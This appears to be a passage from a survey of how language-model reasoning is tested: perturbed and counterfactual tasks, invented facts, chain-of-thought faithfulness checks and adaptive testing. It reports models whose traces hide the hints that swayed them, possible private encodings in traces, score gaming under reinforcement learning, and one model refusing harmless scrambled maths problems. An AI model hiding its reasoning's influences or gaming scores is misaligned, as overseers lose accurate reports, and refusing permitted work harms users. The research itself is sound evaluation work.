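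Rewording a puzzle hurt performance less than changing its logic, except when the new wording made knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The trained models almost never solved that version, which changes the rules of the puzzle, as counterfactual tasks do.

### Newer models

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of AIME problems in 13 ways but leaves the mathematics unchanged. It keeps the original numbers because a model that fails on new ones might have made an error in arithmetic rather than reasoning. The alterations include reversing the order of the words, mixing in the words of a second problem, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. A program can undo every change exactly, and the prompt explains how to decode the text where needed.

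Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two openly available models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to get around them. Judged by accuracy alone, Claude would look about as fragile as Nemotron-7B.

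The openly available models may also have failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. They process text in chunks of several letters, so they can have trouble with text split into single characters. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text snaked across the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. Models must also decode each problem and then solve it within a total of about 32,000 tokens. Asking them only to recover the original text would show how many of the failures come from decoding.

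In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding. They gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the openly available models still got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, so long prompts and traces can lower a score even when the final problem hasn't changed.

LPDS, another recent method, searches a template for its hardest instances instead of sampling them at random. This finds failures efficiently, but the result is a worst case and can't be compared with an average. Even a model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version will fail at least one of 50 versions 64% of the time. A tester who finds a hard instance should rerun it several times to see whether the failure is repeatable, and check whether the instance needs longer calculations than the original.

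### What a fair comparison holds constant

To test whether a model depends on having seen a problem before, the tester should make the new version as hard as the original, with numbers of similar size, the same number of steps, and equally clear wording. People can check the wording by answering both versions. Equal difficulty is hard to achieve when an edit requires a new method, so the tester should also include unfamiliar problems that need that method.

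The prompt, the token limit, the number of attempts and the rule for extracting answers should also be the same for both versions. Refusals and unfinished answers need separate counts. The analysis should compare each problem with its own variants, as the mixed model does, and use enough original problems to detect a drop of the expected size. Adding more variants of the same 100 problems doesn't make the score on the originals more precise.

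The most useful addition is a control group of problems the model is unlikely to have seen. Comparing accuracy on these problems and on their edited versions shows how much accuracy changes for reasons other than familiarity. MATH-Perturb allows a rough comparison of this kind, because 164 of its problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the originals and on the simple perturbations.

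| Model and source of problems | Original | Simple perturbation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B, training part | 32.3 | 7.3 | −25.0 |
| MetaMath-13B, test part | 5.2 | 7.8 | +2.6 |
| o1-mini, training part | 93.9 | 93.3 | −0.6 |
| o1-mini, test part | 94.8 | 97.4 | +2.6 |

MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, lost most of its accuracy on altered problems from the MATH training set but none on those from the test set. Harder numbers or clumsy wording would probably have affected both groups, so memorization is the most likely explanation. o1-mini shows no such pattern, but the comparison is less informative for newer models because the test set is also public, and a model that had memorized both sets would show similar drops on each.

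## Testing under changed rules and invented facts

A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task given under changed rules or facts. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, only because we write numbers in base 10. In base 9, the second digit from the right counts nines, so 16 means fifteen, 64 means fifty-eight, and 1/4 is wrong. Tests such as GSM-Symbolic change the numbers in a problem but not the rules of arithmetic, so a well-practiced method still works. Counterfactual tasks test whether a model can adapt the method to conditions that are rarer in its training data.

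### Eleven tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer y under a set of conditions w, which they call a world:

f_w(x) = y

For addition, w includes the number base. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 7 + 2 makes 10, which stands for one nine and no ones. The solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes 10, so the answer is 100. The procedure differs between the two bases only in when to carry.

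If both versions are equally hard, a model with a general method for addition should do about equally well on them. But a model could also fail because it overlooked or misunderstood the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

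They made 11 pairs of tasks and tested four models. The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the pairs when it was prompted to think step by step. GPT-4 was generally the strongest of the four.

| Task | Changed condition | Familiar version (%) | Changed version (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a program prints | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
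| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locate objects from compass directions | Directions rotated by 90 degrees | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Name a given note of a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

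The chess result is worse than it looks, because guessing would get 50%.

Misunderstanding the instruction can't explain most of these drops. In base 9, GPT-4 failed 10% of the comprehension checks but 61% of the additions. But passing the check shows only that a model can apply the rule once, and an addition requires applying it in every column and tracking the carries.

The changed versions may also be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no objective way to measure this. Compared with base 10, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

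Differences among the changed versions are better evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 16 has more digits than base 11 and is further from base 10, so it was probably easier because it was more common in the training data.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum. GPT-4 mostly scored above chance on the changed versions, and models that did better on a familiar task usually did better on the changed one too. Seeing 16 worked additions in base 9 also raised GPT-4's score to 88.4% and cut the gap with base 10 from 59.6 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained, but a model that had only memorized sums in base 10 would probably not gain so much from 16 examples.

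Wu and colleagues' argument from longer numbers is weaker. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the smaller drop in base 10 to memorization. However, a model that adds column by column will also lose less accuracy if it makes fewer errors per column. If the two extra digits are as hard as the first two, accuracy in base 9 should fall to 0.386², or 14.9%, close to the observed 14.6%. The same calculation for base 10 gives 96%, so accuracy there fell by more than expected.

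### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

A long exchange about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to interpret a drop in performance. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m.

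Similar puzzles are available online, so GPT-3 might have learned from them. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, made the puzzles less familiar by shuffling the alphabet and using steps of two letters instead of one. Their alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r becomes t n j a, because b is two places after k and a is two places after r.

GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well. The two types it could handle were sorting letters and removing a repeated one, which don't require finding any new letters. To check comprehension, Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on the ordinary alphabet with the new prompt, and on the shuffled alphabet with steps of one. In all but one case, it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. They took this as evidence that it could process the changes, but 30% is a lenient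 threshold.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting rather than analogy. They argued that solvers must convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. Their error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two.

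Hodel and West's puzzles were already public when this GPT-4 was trained, so Webb and colleagues ran two controls for memorization. GPT-4 with code did nearly as well with a newly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared, did about as badly as the newer one.

These controls make memorization an unlikely explanation for the success, but they don't show that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 could reason at length before answering when it had code, but was told to give only the answer when it didn't. The extra reasoning alone might have helped. Webb and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did when it could reason at length without code. Some of the errors do fit their explanation. GPT-4 with code failed nine of the ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two, and it used code to measure the step only in the one it solved.

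Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the counting explanation because a solver only has to find the next letter in the list and doesn't need to know its position. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with symbols, and checked whether GPT-4 could find neighboring letters. It named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. But on the simplest analogies it averaged 45.2% across all the alphabets, compared with 75.4% for people. People's accuracy was fairly constant across alphabets, while the accuracy of all three GPT models fell. People and models both did badly on the hardest analogies, with people at 26.0% and GPT-4 at 19.5%.

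Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles in which the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 beat people when the blank was in the usual place, the bottom right corner, but not when it was elsewhere.

| Version of the grid | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank at the bottom right | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Blank in a random position | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |

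Trouble with counting probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank moved. In a separate check, it correctly located the blank in all nine positions. The format may matter, though, because language models learn to predict what comes next in a text, and the answer comes next only when the blank is last. Otherwise, the model has to go back and fill it in. The prompt also told GPT-4 to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell chose not to test step-by-step prompts or models trained to reason because they were examining claims about simple prompts.

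Researchers still disagree about whether solving the puzzles with code counts as reasoning by analogy. Code can turn "x y l k becomes x y l b" into "1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 6", which is a much more familiar kind of pattern. Lewis and Mitchell object that this defeats the purpose of using a strange alphabet. Webb and colleagues consider looking up positions a separate skill from finding the rule, and note that GPT-4 came up with this approach without being told to use it. Their results suggest that GPT-4 could find many of the rules, so its failures without code are poor evidence that it can't reason by analogy, though the cause of those failures is still unclear.

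The two sides also got different results on whether the changes made the puzzles harder for people. Hodel and West's students did about equally well with steps of one and steps of two, but Webb and colleagues' online participants did significantly worse with steps of two.

Researchers have since looked for evidence inside the models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies components that convert words into abstract variables, continue the pattern of variables, and then look up the word that belongs in the next place. This suggests that models can represent some rules abstractly, but it doesn't show that they apply them reliably. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that models solved letter puzzles in ordinary alphabetical order. But after two examples of a rule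 that moves the first letter back by one, one of Google's Gemma models got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

### New rules in mathematics problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested two small Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems from MATH so that each stated a false rule and required the solver to use it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

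One problem changes the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The task is to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The model multiplied first as usual, got −2 for the numerator, and answered 1.

Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied the new rule, and the larger model did so 41.2% of the time. They give three examples of the error but don't count how many of the failures it explains.

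Some of the rules may also look like mistakes in the problem. In one problem, average speed is defined as time divided by distance, and the model has to find the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The model gave the normal answer, 60 km/h. Chen and colleagues list 1/60 km/h as the correct answer, but time divided by distance is measured in hours per kilometer. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so unclear problems probably account for only part of the drop.

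A comprehension check would help show whether the models overlooked the new rules or couldn't apply them. Chen and colleagues also don't report how the models scored on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the training made the models more rigid, less rigid or neither.

### Invented people, places and dates

Changing the facts in a document is less disruptive than changing a rule of mathematics, because the same reasoning still works. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if a document listed 9 injured and 5 dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Claude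 Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people reviewed them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

The measure for each question is

change = average accuracy on the ten invented versions − accuracy on the original

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models, scoring 95.67% on the originals and 92.30% on the invented versions. The drop of 3.4 points is small, but the error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The drop was larger, between 6.5 and 8.1 points for all nine models, on questions that required reasoning and had different answers in the invented versions.

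Recalling the real answer instead of reasoning explains very few of the models' failures. If it were a common cause, wrong answers about an invented space program would often be facts about Apollo. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real answer, depending on the model.

Familiar facts can still interfere less directly. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Real and invented facts together may be especially hard for a model because they contradict what it has learned about people and places it still recognizes. More reasoning didn't remove the accuracy gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, but the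 increase was not statistically significant.

The nine models' scores on the reasoning questions dropped by similar amounts, which is a little suspicious because their overall accuracy varied widely. Familiarity might affect them all equally, but a flaw in the test could produce the same pattern. If a few percent of the invented versions had a wrong answer key or no longer made sense, every model would lose points on them. Having people answer both versions would help rule this out.

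MemoReason shows that a gap persisted in at least one strong model from early 2026. This gap can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 59.6-point gap in base 9, because reading about an invented person is much less of a change than adding in another base. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found all of them far from perfect at working out the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world. But tracing long chains of consequences is difficult even without a strange premise, so these scores don't measure how much the premise lowered accuracy. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy the newest models lose when the rules change. Repeating the 2023 tests might not settle this, since the tasks have been public for years and may no longer be unfamiliar.

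### Separating the explanations for a drop

A lower score under changed conditions may reflect reliance on memory, an unfamiliar format or a harder task. These causes can occur together, and each requires different controls.

| Possible cause | Useful controls | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on memory | Compare common and rare changes of similar difficulty, and count wrong answers that follow the old rule | The model does better in base 8 than in base 9, or answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9 |
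| Unfamiliar format | Use the new wording or layout with the old rule, and add a comprehension check | The score falls even when the rule stays the same |
| Harder task | Give both versions to people, and compare the changed task with familiar tasks that need as many steps | People also do worse, or the model does equally badly on the familiar tasks |

Wrong answers can suggest why a model failed. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100. A model that answers 89 has given the base-10 answer, while one that answers 90 has carried from the first column but not from the second. Both answers are marked wrong, but only the first suggests that the model ignored the new rule. However, memory of the old rule can also disrupt a calculation without supplying the final answer, so a low count of old-rule answers doesn't rule out its influence.

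Human scores are useful for finding unclear or unexpectedly hard problems, which is how Hodel and West used them. But a change may not be equally hard for people and models, since they have different weaknesses. A more direct control would be to train two small models, one mostly on base 10 and the other mostly on base 9. Both models should do worse in base 9 if it is inherently harder, but each should do better in the base it has practiced if the difference comes from familiarity.

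Giving a model a tool can show whether it fails because it lacks a particular skill, provided that nothing else changes. For the letter puzzles, this would mean testing GPT-4 with and without code, each with and without room to reason before answering. If it did as well by reasoning at length without code as it did with code, difficulty with counting would no longer explain why it failed when it had to answer immediately.

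## Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

A valid trace can be unfaithful, for example when a model has memorized that 16/64 is 1/4 but writes out a division by 16. Such a trace is poor evidence of how the model will handle a fraction it hasn't memorized. Researchers test faithfulness by editing the trace or adding something to the prompt and looking at what changes.

### Cutting the trace short and adding mistakes

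Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer without further reasoning. If the model gives the same answer however early the trace is cut, the removed sentences didn't affect it.

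Their other main test also plants an error, as the audits of judges do, but it tests the model solving the problem. A second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the solver continues from there. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people owned a TV, and 24% of those owned at least four. The original trace multiplied the two percentages and correctly got 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the solver got 6%, which wasn't one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

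Lanham and colleagues plot how often the answer stays the same against how much of the trace comes before the edit. Their score is the area above the curve, which is 0 if the edits never change the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
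| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing a trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. Answers can depend on the trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only a point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

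A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its traces more than one with 175 billion did on seven of the eight sets, and on addition problems dependence grew as the problems got harder. This makes sense if a model relies on its trace mainly when it can't answer without one. Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy, and that rewording it barely lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from the trace's content, rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. These results are from 2023, though, and current traces are far longer than four sentences.

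An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The solver may notice the planted mistake and correct it, which is good reasoning, but the test counts this as ignoring the trace. Or the solver may be able to reach the answer through the trace or from memory, and use memory only when the tester removes the trace. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning and compare it with their results.

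### Where the text states the answer

A changed answer can mislead too. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, took worked solutions from GSM8K, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and corrupted the first, middle or last third. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 97% correctly when given the intact solutions. Corrupting either of the first two thirds did not lower accuracy, while corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%. That drop seems to depend mostly on the answer line rather than on the calculations in the last third. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the rest of the solution alone, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

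Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the same model.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100 | 40 |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95 | 2 |

The answer line matters more than the reasoning. Garcia puts the effect of corrupted reasoning at 5 points or less, but this holds only when the answer line is correct and the model can copy it. When the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%.

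The problem seems to fade in larger models. On one version of the test, Qwen 2.5 models followed a wrong answer line 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. Garcia didn't test any closed models from the leading labs.

Garcia presents the first experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' procedure, but Lanham and colleagues had the solver rewrite everything after the mistake, so the stated answer could change along with the reasoning. Garcia kept the later text, which contained the original answer. The critique applies more directly to cutting a trace short, because this usually removes the sentence that states the answer.

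He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME problems and got accuracies of 13%, 33% and 60%. These partial traces already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences of a full trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark they tried, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence containing the answer.

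The earlier steps may still have been useful when the model wrote them. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own traces. After the first step, the model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved. A model may need the steps to find an answer but, when given the finished text, read the answer from it.

Garcia recommends that such studies measure accuracy on the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt every part of the trace. Rerunning the test without the answer line is the most informative addition, but the text that replaces the line has to be chosen carefully. When a neutral sentence replaced it, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% before Garcia had corrupted anything.

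### Training on final answers

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could make traces more important or less. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this with two scores. *Causal importance* tracks how the probability of the model's final answer changes as it reads more of its trace:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

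T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of a trace and 0.9 for the second. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the CIR is about 0.27.

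*Sufficiency* measures whether the trace is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and have another model solve the problem twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17, so training on answers didn't reliably improve either. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 puzzles. Where it was close to 0, they conclude that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write. A low score alone can't establish that, because causal importance would be only 0.05 if the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 came a tenth of the way through and the model spent the rest of the trace checking its work.

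A second experiment strengthens their conclusion. They trained the same model to answer without a trace. On puzzles where both scores had ended low, it scored about 5 points higher on average than the model that wrote traces, so the traces do seem to have been unnecessary for those puzzles. On the other puzzles, it scored 18 points lower.

This also limits Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning. The argument assumes that sound traces lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. If the model doesn't need its trace to reach the answer, both kinds lead to right answers equally often, and the reward doesn't favor either.

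Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight puzzles with weak traces, they first trained the model on 64 explanations written by o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either score to the reward also worked, with no loss of accuracy. A model trained on a score can learn to game it, for instance by copying the question into its trace to raise sufficiency. The gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed such copying. But a model could also raise its causal importance just by delaying its answer, and they don't report checking for this. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters.

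### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced a different test in 2023, which changes the prompt and leaves the trace alone. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The score is

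acknowledgment rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models and found that they acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, but acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorized access to the answer key 79.4% of the time.

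These rates depend heavily on how the test is run. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. For Qwen3.5-27B, changing only the method of deciding whether a trace acknowledged the hint changed the rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the switches may be unrelated to the hint.

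### Useful but incomplete traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful in what it includes. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so they consider many of these traces incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also apply the pass@k formula, counting traces that mention the hint instead of correct answers. For one small Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor was close to 90%. For hints hidden in the formatting or in data tags, extra attempts barely helped the small models. They take the difference as a sign that the professor's influence was present all along and needed more attempts to appear. But different base rates would produce the same pattern. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning a hint, at least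 one in 16 will do so 89% of the time, and with a 0.5% chance the figure is 8%. At either rate, someone who reads a single trace will usually find no mention of the hint.

Their other argument is better. They took traces written under a hint that didn't mention it, and gave them to the model with the original question, without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, trace written under the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original trace)

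With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint worked partly through the trace. Some of the effect may come from traces that contain the hinted answer, since Garcia found that small models tend to copy stated answers. A trace can also influence the answer without any mention of what influenced the trace, in which case a reader would see an argument for B and not learn that the professor hint prompted it.

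The case that an answer depends on the trace is strongest when a problem is too long to solve without writing. He et al. start from the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass, which Nwadike et al. also stress, and prove a theorem about editing. If a tester replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on the original, the model can do no better than the best computation with a fixed number of successive stages. On a task where every such computation does badly, a high score must come from the content of the trace.

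He and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the trace by training small models to combine up to 128 operations, each drawn from a set of 60, into a single operation. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation were always right. When the researchers replaced this trace with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows how far a model could get without a trace, but the losses are large. Erasing the trace lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME problems from 2024 by 82 points. On the easier MATH-500, the best of the four models they tested still solved 33% of the problems without a trace.

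A trace for a hard problem is therefore better evidence about the model than a trace for an easy one. Even then, the theorem shows only that the model uses what it wrote, and it would also hold if the model wrote its steps in a private code.

### Access to the trace

All of these methods require the trace, which testers can't always get. Anyone who runs an openly available model can read and edit everything it writes, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Santano tested, Google supplies only a summary of the trace.

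A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out a wrong step, or the correction that followed it, so a step-by-step score partly measures the summarizer. The full trace might also mention a planted hint that the summary omits. Cutting a summary short or adding a mistake to it tests how the model responds to the summary, not whether it relied on its own reasoning. Measuring causal importance also requires the probability of the answer at each point in the trace.

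The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would normally leave out most of the reasoning. With a closed model, a tester can still change the problem and compare the answers.

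## Choosing each question from the answers so far

An *adaptive test* chooses each question from an existing bank based on the answers so far, as many licensing exams for doctors and nurses do. The tester needs to see only the model's answers. A model that can reduce 36/84 can almost certainly reduce 2/4, so asking for both wastes a question. In other tests, the tester writes follow-up questions along the way instead of using a bank.

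### Ability, difficulty and information

Adaptive tests usually rely on *item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates an examinee's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, P is 50%. The question's *discrimination*, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability. The ability scale is arbitrary, but testers usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

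The tester first estimates a and b for every question from the answers of many earlier examinees, a step known as *calibration*. The two values then determine how much a new answer would narrow down someone's ability. This quantity is the question's *information*:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is θ = 0. A question with a = 1.5 and b = 0 has a P of 0.5 and carries 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 units of information. A question with a = 1 and b = 2 has a P of 0.12 and carries only 0.10, because the model is already expected to fail it. The test therefore uses the first question.

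Each answer the model gives changes the estimate of its ability. A common method starts from a bell curve of plausible abilities centered on 0, then gives more weight to the abilities that best explain the answers. With this method, a right answer to the first question raises the estimate to about 0.5, and a wrong one lowers it to about −0.5. The test then recalculates how informative each remaining question is at the new estimate and picks the next one, which tends to be harder after a right answer.

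The loop ends when the estimate is precise enough. The information from each question is added to a total, and the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. Twenty questions like the first one give a total of 11.25 and a standard error of about 0.30. It would take 107 questions like the second to reach the same standard error. An adaptive test therefore selects questions that the model has a roughly even chance of answering correctly, whereas LPDS searches for the instances that the model is most likely to fail.

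### How many questions this saves

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive tests to track models through training, when developers need to test the same model repeatedly. They calibrated six benchmarks using answers from 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training.

They compared three methods on two measures, and lower is better on both. Rank error is how far a model's predicted rank is from its actual rank on a second benchmark that tests the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score moves up and down from one point in training to the next, relative to its overall change.

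| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, scored by ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 10 questions, scoring by ability and choosing questions adaptively both help. With 500, adaptive selection barely affects the rank error but still cuts the fluctuation by more than half. The number of questions needed for a fixed level of precision also varies. For one model on HellaSwag, it was about 20 early in training and more than 80 midway through.

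Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models. They took the answers of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard, calibrated the questions on 90% of the models and tested the rest. Their version of item response theory adds a third parameter, c, for the chance that even a very weak model gets the question right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

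At each step, the test picks one of the five most informative questions at random. It stops once the standard error reaches a target, but never before 30 questions. The table compares the results for a target of 0.1 with those from 100 random questions. The errors are average differences from the ability and accuracy measured on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Adaptive questions asked | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, adaptive (points) | Accuracy error, random (points) |
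|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The 41 questions are less than 1% of HellaSwag's 5,600. But for someone who only wants to know a model's accuracy, 100 random questions work about as well and are much simpler to choose.

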